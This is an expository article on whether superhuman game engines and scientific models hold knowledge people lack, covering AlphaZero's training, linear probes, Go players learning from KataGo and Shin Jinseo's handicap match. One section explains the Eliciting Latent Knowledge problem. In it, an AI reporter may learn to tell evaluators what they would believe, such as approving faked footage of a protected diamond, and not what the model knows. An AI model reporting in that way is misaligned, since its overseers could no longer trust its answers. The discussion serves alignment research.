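# Superhuman game engines and scientific models as sources of knowledge people lack

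## What it means for a machine to know something people do not

A narrow system is a machine-learning model that performs only one task. Examples include chess and Go engines, programs that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and models that read one kind of medical image, such as scans of the eye. Some narrow systems do their task better than any person, which suggests that they know things about chess, proteins or the human eye that nobody has ever known. Researchers in several fields have tried to find out whether that is true, what such knowledge consists of, and whether people can learn it.

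Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have their own interest in the question. They expect people to rely on systems that understand some matters better than their supervisors do, and they want such a system to report what it knows, even where its supervisors would believe something else. Nobody can test a method for this without a machine that already knows more than its teachers about something. ("Know" is a modest word here: the information is present in the model's computation, in a form that the rest of the computation can use. Whether any experience goes with it is a separate matter.)

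### How an AlphaZero-type engine works

An engine is a program that plays a board game, usually by evaluating positions and searching through possible continuations. For decades, people designed the evaluation. The 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, scored a position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and it searched tens of millions of positions a second. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero without a human-designed evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described how AlphaZero started from the rules of a game and random play.

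AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number that estimates how the game will end. Earlier programs used separate networks for these jobs, called the policy network and the value network, and people still use those names for the two parts of AlphaZero's network.

Tree search examines possible continuations before a move, using the network's move probabilities and position evaluations. The program follows a line of play from the current position, at each step taking the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value the search has found beyond that move so far. U is a bonus that grows with the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits it. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program passes the result back up the line before starting the next one.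 After some hundreds of these passes, the visit counts show which moves have held up. In a simple example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), the network at first favors a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and the visits shift to a safer move.

Training runs on self-play. The engine plays both sides of a game with the search switched on, and every position then supplies two targets: π, the search's distribution of preferences over the moves, and z, the final result (+1, 0 or −1). The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

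(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities p towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets for the next round.

No person supplies the answers the network trains on in this loop, so human opinion doesn't limit what it can learn. An experiment with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, supports this. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. It predicted those moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but it played much worse.

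### What an Elo rating measures

People usually describe an engine's strength with an Elo rating, which is calculated from its game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook of the international chess federation (FIDE), gives the approximation P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the stronger player's rating lead and P is that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win.

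*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and reports an expected score of 0.68. The Elo formula gives a lower figure for that lead: P = 1/(1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 1/1.65 ≈ 0.61, so the stronger player should collect about 61 points from a hundred games. An expected score of 0.68 would take a lead of about 130 Elo points.

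Ratings from different groups of players do not share a scale. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a chess network rated 2895 against people in online blitz and 2299 in a tournament among engines. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the engine lists in April 2026 rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, at 3444. Those ratings predict the result of a match between the two engines quite well, but the result of a match against a person only loosely.

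### Computation or knowledge

A machine can beat people without knowing anything they don't. Schut and colleagues distinguish three sources of superhuman performance: sheer computation, a new way of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not possess.

When an engine wins by computation alone, only the search tree fully explains why its move is good. The tree contains thousands of lines of play, any of which a patient player could verify, but they are of little help in the next position. A person can learn more from a new use of a familiar idea. Every strong chess player knows that one can advance the pawns at the edge of the board, but analysts who went through AlphaZero's games noticed that it did this unusually often. A person who understood when the advance works would play better in the next game. The same is true of patterns that people have never noticed.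 AlphaGo Zero came to favor corner sequences that professionals had not known, and Go players still discuss move 37 of an earlier AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol as an idea no human would have had. Schut and colleagues count both the new use and the new pattern as superhuman knowledge, which is sensible because a person could learn either from the machine and apply it elsewhere.

Switching off an engine's search shows how much of its strength comes from computation. Braun's small chess network has a rating of 1,658 when it plays the move it assigns the highest probability, and 3,251 when it searches 100,000 times before each move with the same weights. By the Elo formula, the searchless version should score about one point in ten thousand games against the searching version. Without search, AlphaGo Zero dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, nearly 700 points below the version of AlphaGo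 that had beaten Lee Sedol. In chess, Miłosz and colleagues credit the best searchless networks with the strength of a human master. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because the ratings come from online blitz and engine pools, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

Most of the evidence for superhuman play comes from a network and a search working together, but the network may still contribute a great deal. In 2017 AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and over a hundred games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. This comparison somewhat overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, since a neural network does far more arithmetic per position. People also rely on calculation, and a grandmaster who had to move at a glance would play worse too.

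Computing and knowing are not sharply distinct, because training stores the results of past searches in the network's weights. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network to learn what is stored there.

### Activations and probes

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of AlphaZero with twenty main layers. Each of these layers produces 16,384 unlabelled numbers, 256 for every square of the board.

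A linear probe is a simple model that estimates one property of a position from this list of activations. The researcher picks a property that a program can compute for any position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. The researcher then runs many positions through the network (McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 per property) and records the activations z at one layer. Next, the researcher fits a weight for each activation and a constant b, so that the weighted sum w · z + b comes as close as possible to the property's true value, and tests the probe on positions not used in the fitting. If the probe is accurate on those positions, the layer carries the information in an easily readable form.

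The input already contains everything about a position, so the network can only rearrange that information, which can make some properties easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network's processing had contributed, and on random numbers, to make sure that the probes could not fit just anything. Even a good probe shows only a correlation, so the network may carry a property that does not affect its moves.

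*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports that a simple probe of the activations in Leela's network predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of puzzles. Activations on that future move's target square also had an unusually strong effect on the network's current move, which is evidence that the network uses this information as well as representing it. A network can therefore look ahead to some extent even when it plays without a search tree.

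A network sometimes finds a winning move but doesn't play it, so its moves alone can understate what it has worked out. Miłosz and colleagues describe an experiment by Sandmann and colleagues on a related, smaller network. In tactical puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often found that move, but the final layer then overrode it in favour of a safer one. Adjusting the activations restored most of the suppressed wins.

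### Eliciting latent knowledge

In chess, such an override can lose the game. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider cases where the stakes are higher and nobody can tell that anything has gone wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer.

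"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many mechanisms for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the actions with the best-looking result. But some sequences of actions lead to footage that looks excellent when the diamond is gone, perhaps because a thief has left a convincing fake or somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must in some way have taken the fake or the tampering into account, while the people see only a diamond on a pedestal.

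The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will keep answering correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's own model of the situation into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as the answer. Both answer yes if the diamond sits untouched in plain view, and no if a thief carries it out past the camera. They disagree about the perfect fake, where the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes, which the labelers would have marked as correct.

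The training set contains only cases that the labelers can judge, and the two reporters agree on all of them. Their training error is therefore the same, so the data provide no basis for choosing the honest one. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training that depends only on a system's behaviour and doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, the training may still produce a simulator. The title slightly overstates the result. The proofs show that such training can't guarantee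 honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely, and they don't rule out methods that inspect a system's internals.

### What it takes to tell the two reporters apart

An experimenter who wants to detect a human simulator needs a question that it would answer differently from a direct translator. That requires a knowledge gap, which is a difference between what a model can tell about a case and what the people who label its training data can tell. Sometimes the model simply has more data. The gap can also exist when both have the same data, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator who can't interpret them. The same is true in chess, where the engine and the player see the same board. The gap is defined relative to the labelers, not humanity at large, so an engine of master strength has a knowledge gap over a beginner. It also depends on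 the question. If the question is how many pawns are left, no engine has a knowledge gap over a person who can count.

The experimenter also needs ground truth, the correct answer from a source independent of the model and its labelers' opinions. Without it, the experimenter cannot tell whether a reporter that disagrees with the labelers is honest and well informed or just wrong. Christiano and colleagues agree that labels better than human judgment would favour the direct translator, but they doubt that this is enough in the worst case. A reporter might learn to simulate a better-informed person who would see through every trick in the training set but still miss tricks beyond human understanding.

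Ground truth can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model knew the right one. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the system's own best guess, so a mistaken model can still be honest. To show that a reporter withheld something, one must show that the model had the right answer. According to Christiano and colleagues, the clearest sign of this is a model that correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

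For narrow systems, ground truth comes from four kinds of check. The most familiar is play. A player who follows a sound move or lesson should win more often, though a win reflects a long run of decisions and can't confirm any single belief about a position. An exact solution is stronger where it exists, as it does for chess endings with few enough pieces that computers have worked out every line to the end. For proteins, biologists can measure a structure or the effect of a mutation in the laboratory and compare the result with the prediction. For medical images, researchers can compare the model's predictions with hospital records, which often include the patient's age, sex or later diagnosis.

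## Go players learning from AlphaGo and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player removes a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Professionals had refined their theories of the game for centuries before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo and its successors gave them stronger moves and estimates of who was winning but didn't explain either, so players had to work out the reasons themselves. Researchers have since studied players' game records to see how their play changed.

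### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move, Move 37, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it toward the edge of the board, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers told their students to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, because a higher one leaves the opponent too much territory underneath.

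*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the recollections of two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul for the match, remembers players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. In the London office, the colleague explaining the games to staff paused, and Marc Lanctot and others spent the next hour or two debating what the plan could be.

Silver credits move 37 with winning the game, though the result alone can't confirm that. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, later analyzed the game with KataGo, a more recent engine, and found that its estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning rose most sharply at move 50. This doesn't count against move 37, because an accurate estimate already assumes that both sides will play well. Even a brilliant move only keeps the estimate where it was, and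 it rises when the opponent makes a mistake.

Professionals also adopted the idea, and according to Silver they now consider such a shoulder hit reasonable. But Go players have followed authority before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. An engine that beats everybody has at least as much authority as Go Seigen, so players might well copy its moves without understanding them.

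### Learning from an engine's numbers

A professional could have asked Go Seigen to explain his reasons, but a player using an engine can only change the position and see how the engine's evaluation changes.

AlphaGo estimated the chance of winning, which is hard to learn from because the estimate stays near 100% after good and careless moves alike when one side is far ahead. An engine that maximizes this estimate also gives away points it doesn't need. In 2016, this puzzled people who saw AlphaGo make "slack" moves in games it was winning.

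KataGo, an open-source engine created by David Wu, also estimates the final margin in points, the unit players themselves count during a game. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, describes an early version that matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero for Go, after training for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. This took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo. Players could soon run a very strong engine at home.

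Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the games writer Frank Lantz that he comes up with his own theories about Go and uses KataGo to find evidence against the bad ones. He might think, for example, that one way of playing a position is worth half a point more than another. If he tries it and KataGo's estimate drops by three points instead, he works out why and tests a better theory. In the past he would have had to take the word of stronger players, and probably travel to Asia to find enough of them.

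Morse finds that many weaker players now treat Go as if it had an answer sheet. They look at the engine's move before they have thought of a question, and then feel far too sure that the move is right. Language models attached to Go engines can now generate explanations in English, but for most of the past decade players had only the engines' moves and numbers.

### New moves and fewer patterns

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that after the engines arrived, professionals made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before. According to Beheim, they argue more broadly that engines have improved people's reasoning and not merely given them moves to copy.

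But copying could produce both results. The first professional to copy a new engine move plays something no person had played before, and if the move is good, the quality of professional play also rises. The main problem with this explanation is the size of the game. Beheim counts about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves. Professionals play only a tiny fraction of these, but by the middle of a game they have nearly always reached a position they have never studied.

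Beheim's own study covers a much longer period, using 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, from a database that Go historians maintain. Beheim rotated and reflected the records so that equivalent openings would match, then compared the first two moves. One of the study's measures of diversity is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of games that begin in a particular way. H is 0 if every game begins the same way, 1 if players divide equally between two openings, and about 0.47 if 90% of them choose one of the two.

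New openings multiplied in the early twentieth century, and many died out during the Cold War. Change sped up again with the internet and superhuman engines, but the engines altered the distribution of openings only modestly and briefly. Beheim takes this as a sign that people and engines had converged. That is plausible for the start of the game, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during its 40 days of training before replacing some of them with its own. But the measure covers only the first two moves, so it would stay the same even if professionals changed their minds about every later move, including shoulder hits on the fifth line.

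The diversity of openings has also declined recently. Meanwhile, many small circles of players have given way to a few large ones, so new ideas may now reach everyone quickly even without engines. Engines probably also reduce diversity, because players everywhere now consult the same few programs. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), which Cerioli and colleagues cite, Choi and colleagues linked the use of AI with convergence on fewer patterns.

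A fall in diversity is compatible with the finding that professionals play more new moves. Novelty is how much a move differs from past play, and diversity is how much players differ from each other. If every professional adopts the same new engine move in the same year, novelty rises and diversity falls.

### Strategic tension from 1980 to 2026

Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, which players can't easily copy move by move. It arises because a Go player must keep deciding whether to secure a weak group now or leave it and play elsewhere. The more of these decisions the players leave open, the more likely one stone is to affect several parts of the board at once.

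The calculation starts from KataGo's estimate of who will eventually own each point, which runs from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The researchers divide the position into groups of stones and contested zones, which are empty areas that could still go to either player. They then add a stone at a random empty point, record how the ownership estimates change, and repeat this at other points. If the estimates for two areas tend to change together, in the same or opposite directions, the areas depend on each other. The researchers link these areas with a weight that is larger when they are close together.

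The tension of a position is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Two areas joined by a link of weight w have a tension of w. If a third area depends on only one of them, the tension is √2 · w (about 1.4w), and if all three depend on one another, it is 2w. Tension therefore rises as more areas of the board depend on one another. For each period, the researchers averaged the tension at each move number across many games, then added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

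They did this for about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Leela Zero, another open-source engine, scored slightly higher than recent professionals around the middle of the game.

Random play produces high tension, and beginners produce even more because they crowd their stones together and fight over everything. Tension falls as amateurs improve, so the rise among professionals is not what one would expect from ordinary improvement. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that engines taught professionals to handle more complicated positions.

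The dates only partly support this. The rise began in 2008–2011, when programs such as Crazy Stone had started to use tree search but none could beat a top professional, so professionals probably learned little from them. The internet or a change in the mix of players in the sample may have contributed. The peak after AlphaGo's victory is easier to attribute to engines, but there is no comparison group of professionals who didn't use them.

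Cerioli and colleagues also checked whether professionals had picked up the engines' more visible habits. Programs in computer Go tournaments play farther from the previous move than people do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three. This is limited evidence against imitation, because many of the tournament programs were weak and not the ones that professionals study, and Leela Zero's habits were close to those of people.

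Cerioli and colleagues studied errors in 200 recent professional games, looking only at games that either side could still win. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle game and approached 15% near the end. This suggests that players had memorized their openings and then had to think for themselves, but fatigue, shortage of time and harder positions would produce the same pattern. Without a similar count for older games, nobody can tell whether professionals now handle the middle game better than they used to.

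### Principles and memorized sequences

Morse told Lantz that the real lesson players have learned from the engines is a general one, that they can break off any standard sequence as soon as another part of the board becomes more important. When the engines appeared, many people had expected that everyone would have to copy their new corner sequences. KataGo often starts several standard sequences, leaves them unfinished and returns to them in a different order, so that the opponent's usual replies add up to a poor result.

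A player who understands this can use it in positions no engine has shown them. Morse thinks top professionals now rely less on exact sequences and more on the principles behind them than they did before AlphaGo, though everyone still has to memorize a few sequences.

Some players also know an engine's moves well enough to disagree with them. In commentaries on his championship games, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, has sometimes mentioned KataGo's recommendation, called it an error and argued for a different move. KataGo does make errors, so he may well be right, but even if he is wrong, he could not make such an argument just by recalling the engine's moves.

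### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, Shin Jinseo studies extensively with AI, and the accuracy of his play has earned him the nickname "shintelligence". Aju News reported that at 18, after losing to the Korean engine HanDol, he saw a big difference in judgment and thought his generation would not find it easy to beat AI even with hard work. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap.

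In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. In this match Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point. Morse values this advantage at about 18 points.

The other conditions also favored Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that he had five hours for each game, followed by periods of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. The organizers also left its handicap mode off. KataGo learns this mode from training games in which one side searches more than the other and learns to choose positions that the weaker side is likely to misplay. Without it, KataGo puts less pressure on its opponent when it is behind.

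In the first game, on July 17, KataGo played a very unusual approach to a corner in the opening. According to Morse's account of Shin's explanation, Shin took it as a sign that the engine would play to exploit him. He defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the center. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned after 245 moves.

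Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. He began with the "flying knife", a long and notoriously difficult corner sequence. According to 羊城晚报, he wanted to fill a large part of the board early to leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo has no stored library of corner sequences, and nothing in its design accounts for an opponent who has one. Morse thinks KataGo entered the corner because the fight there would be too complicated for anyone who had to work it out during the game. Shin had already memorized the right moves from KataGo.

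His moves in the corner therefore show that he could recall the engine's analysis, but not that he could have found or explained it. To judge that, one would want to see how he played when an opponent left the known sequence and he had to punish the mistake. Other players often fail this test, since according to Morse they still trick each other in the flying knife after years of study.

Shin could learn from KataGo's analysis which moves were best in the corner, but he chose the sequence using his own knowledge of both players. He had to work out for himself that a crowded board would suit a person protecting a lead against an engine. The corner sequence settled only the opening. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that he had at one point believed he was losing. He calmed himself, found the right move and then played the endgame accurately. Morse says that no one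 had survived a fight like that against KataGo before.

The third game, on July 21, had no major fight. KataGo initially estimated that Shin had a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He gave up 7 points over about 110 moves of his own, or roughly 0.06 points a move, compared with 14 points, or about 0.1 a move, in the second game. Morse could find no clear mistake in the third game, and he thinks Shin gave up some of the 7 points on purpose, to settle parts of the board and keep the game simple.

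The point estimates show this. The chance of winning was already 99% at the start and could hardly rise, so it is a poor measure of how well Shin played from there.

### Handicap stones as a measure of the gap

Elo ratings can't measure the gap between two players if one of them wins every game, and top professionals have little hope of winning an even game against KataGo. A handicap gives the weaker player a head start, and the head start at which both sides win equally often is an estimate of the gap. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points, so an estimate in stones can be converted to points, the unit used for the score.

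Go players have given each other handicaps for centuries, and they soon tried handicaps with engines. In the forum post *Human vs AI handicap go*, Smith (2019) discussed a game in which Lee Sedol had one extra move at the start against HanDol and won, which surprised many people.

Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the two stones and the extra time were meant to give Shin and KataGo roughly equal chances. The 2–1 result is consistent with that, but three games are too few to measure the gap in strength. Two stones are far from enough for professionals in casual online games against the Chinese engine FineArt, with a minute for each move. Morse told Lantz that FineArt wins about 90% of these games. If Shin had had a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. He is stronger than most of FineArt's opponents,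 but the long time limit and KataGo's settings probably helped him a good deal.

A handicap therefore measures the difference in playing strength under particular conditions, which isn't quite the same as the knowledge gap. It also reflects how much each side can compute in the time allowed, and it changes the weaker player's task, because someone with a large lead can play safe moves that would lose an even game. From Shin's loss of 7 points in the third game, Morse calculated by simple subtraction that Shin could have held KataGo to a close game with only the first move and no komi as his handicap, but didn't believe the result. In such a game, Shin would have had no spare points to give up to keep the game simple.

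Morse thinks most of the gap is knowledge. He considers Shin the better calculator in all three games. Shin could read out two lines of play and see that he would be ahead by seven or eight points in each, but he couldn't reliably tell which was better. KataGo's network compares such positions much more accurately. This agrees with what Shin said about judgment after his loss to HanDol, though people usually expect a computer's advantage to be in calculation. Morse's view is one teacher's impression of three games in which KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. A series of handicap games against KataGo with its search switched off would be a better test.

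The distance from KataGo to perfect play is harder to estimate. Morse believes it is less than one stone, because the best engines can barely beat each other. But engines that learned in similar ways could share mistakes that games between them would not reveal. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so the engines' play can't be compared with perfect play.

The match's sponsors hope to repeat it every year against that year's top-ranked player. Next time they may let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns and turn on its handicap mode, while keeping the handicap at two stones. They could measure how many points each of these settings is worth by changing one at a time and playing enough games.

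## Looking for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Go players see only KataGo's moves and estimates, but McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network itself to find out whether it had learned the concepts people use to think about chess. Their 2021 study and one on the board game Hex from about the same time were the first systematic searches of self-taught engines for known concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, co-wrote the AlphaZero study.

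Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, where, for example, single neurons respond to snow in photographs. But those networks learned from material that people had made or labeled, so they could have picked up the concepts from it. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so if its network represents something like king safety, that is probably because king safety helps to win at chess.

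### How the search worked

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts, such as mobility and threats, from the hand-designed evaluation of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version. They programmed another 116 themselves, mostly simpler, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

They drew their positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activations not only of the finished network but also of copies saved at different points during its million training steps. For every combination of concept, layer and saved copy, they fitted a separate linear probe by minimizing

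(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where zₙ stands for the activations in position n and cₙ for the concept's true value there. The first term makes the probe accurate. The second charges it for the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to manage with a small share of the layer's activations. A probe with more freedom might work out the concept for itself, even if the network had not.

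McGrath and colleagues then scored each probe on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², which is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. They plotted the scores on a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. They used the same positions and fitting procedure throughout, so any difference across the grid had to come from the network.

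### What AlphaZero learned, and in what order

Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training. Stockfish's total score was barely readable before step 16,000. By step 64,000, a probe could predict it from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75, and the r² leveled off at about step 128,000. A second training run from a different random start produced much the same plots.

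Concepts also differed in where in the network they were most readable. One concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn, became more readable all the way through the network, which suggests that the network considers the opponent's possible moves. Threats in general were most readable in an early layer and much less so later. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

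McGrath and colleagues also studied how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. They predicted its value estimate from the concepts alone, using v̂ = tanh(w · c + b), where c lists the concept values, w lists their weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the standard piece values by training step 128,000. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material began to affect the prediction at step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000.

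Kramnik reached a similar account by looking at 100 games from each of three matches between successive copies of the network, before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 16,000 lost to the one from step 32,000 because it evaluated exchanges of pieces poorly. The copy from step 64,000 handled king safety better than its predecessor and won with attacks and long-term sacrifices. The copy from step 128,000 identified which of those attacks would fail, so it sometimes took the sacrificed piece, defended and won.

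He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the copies played 1,000 games from each set. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero improved by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next stretch of training, it gained 152 in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The differences fit his impression but are small, and the quiet openings led to many more draws, which reduce the measured gain regardless of what the network has learned.

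### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero learned its concepts in an order that resembles a beginner's progress, but its first moves became less varied during training, whereas human first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the Shannon entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. AlphaZero started with all twenty first moves about equally likely, an entropy of 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, depending on the training run.

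AlphaZero's opening preferences can differ greatly between training runs. One example is the Ruy Lopez, in which White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black can drive the bishop away with a pawn or ignore it and bring out the other knight, a reply called the Berlin defense. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two of four AlphaZero runs settled on the Berlin soon after mastering the basics, giving it a probability of around 90%. The other two gave the pawn move nearly as much weight as the Berlin.

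Chess theory now regards the two replies as about equally good, so neither pair of runs was wrong. If someone had trained AlphaZero in 1990, its preference for the Berlin might have counted as knowledge that people lacked. But a player of that time who saw only one of the other two runs would have thought it supported the old opinion.

### How far to trust a probe

A probe may read information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues warn that it may also have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) measured how serious these problems are, using a later version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a small neural network.

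They trained copies of this network on data that excluded every position with a particular feature, such as only one side having both bishops. Each copy then played 9,000 games against the normal version, and the loss in Elo showed how much the missing feature mattered. The loss was 31.6 points for positions in which only one side has a queen, 21.7 for the bishop pair and 10.0 for a pair of knights. As a control, they removed positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, which should be irrelevant, and the loss was 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

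The probes did not detect these differences well. They read the bishop pair and the knight pair from the normal network with almost the same accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. For the less important features, they were also about as accurate on a copy whose training never included the feature. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything specific about the feature.

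Across the six features tested, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss. The drop in accuracy after removing a feature from the training data correlated more strongly with the Elo loss, at 0.83, or 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. Six features are very few for a correlation, though, and retraining a large engine for every concept would take a lot of compute.

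Probes can also miss information that a network encodes. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them. It rebuilt positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers. AlphaZero's later layers could likewise still encode the threats that seem to fade there.

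### Probing for the words of Go teachers

Stockfish supplies exact values for its concepts, but nobody has written a program for many of the ideas players talk about. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human commentary instead. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers had reviewed weaker players' games move by move. They then trained probes to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given word. They tested the 30 most common Go terms, with 60 other words as controls.

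They probed ELF OpenGo and a weaker network that had learned by imitating human moves. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains a given word above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91, and "atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.73. The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so learning from human games made little difference.

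As a group, the Go terms were clearly more predictable than the controls. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.89, well above "atari", probably because reviewers use it when certain Go concepts come up. The comments are also unreliable labels. Reviewers leave out what both they and the player can see, and they mention things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board, the average score for ELF OpenGo was 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the Go terms.

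This difference matters a good deal for eliciting latent knowledge. A probe trained on comments is trained as a small human simulator, because it learns when a reviewer would write "atari" rather than when an atari is on the board.

### Changing the activations to test look-ahead

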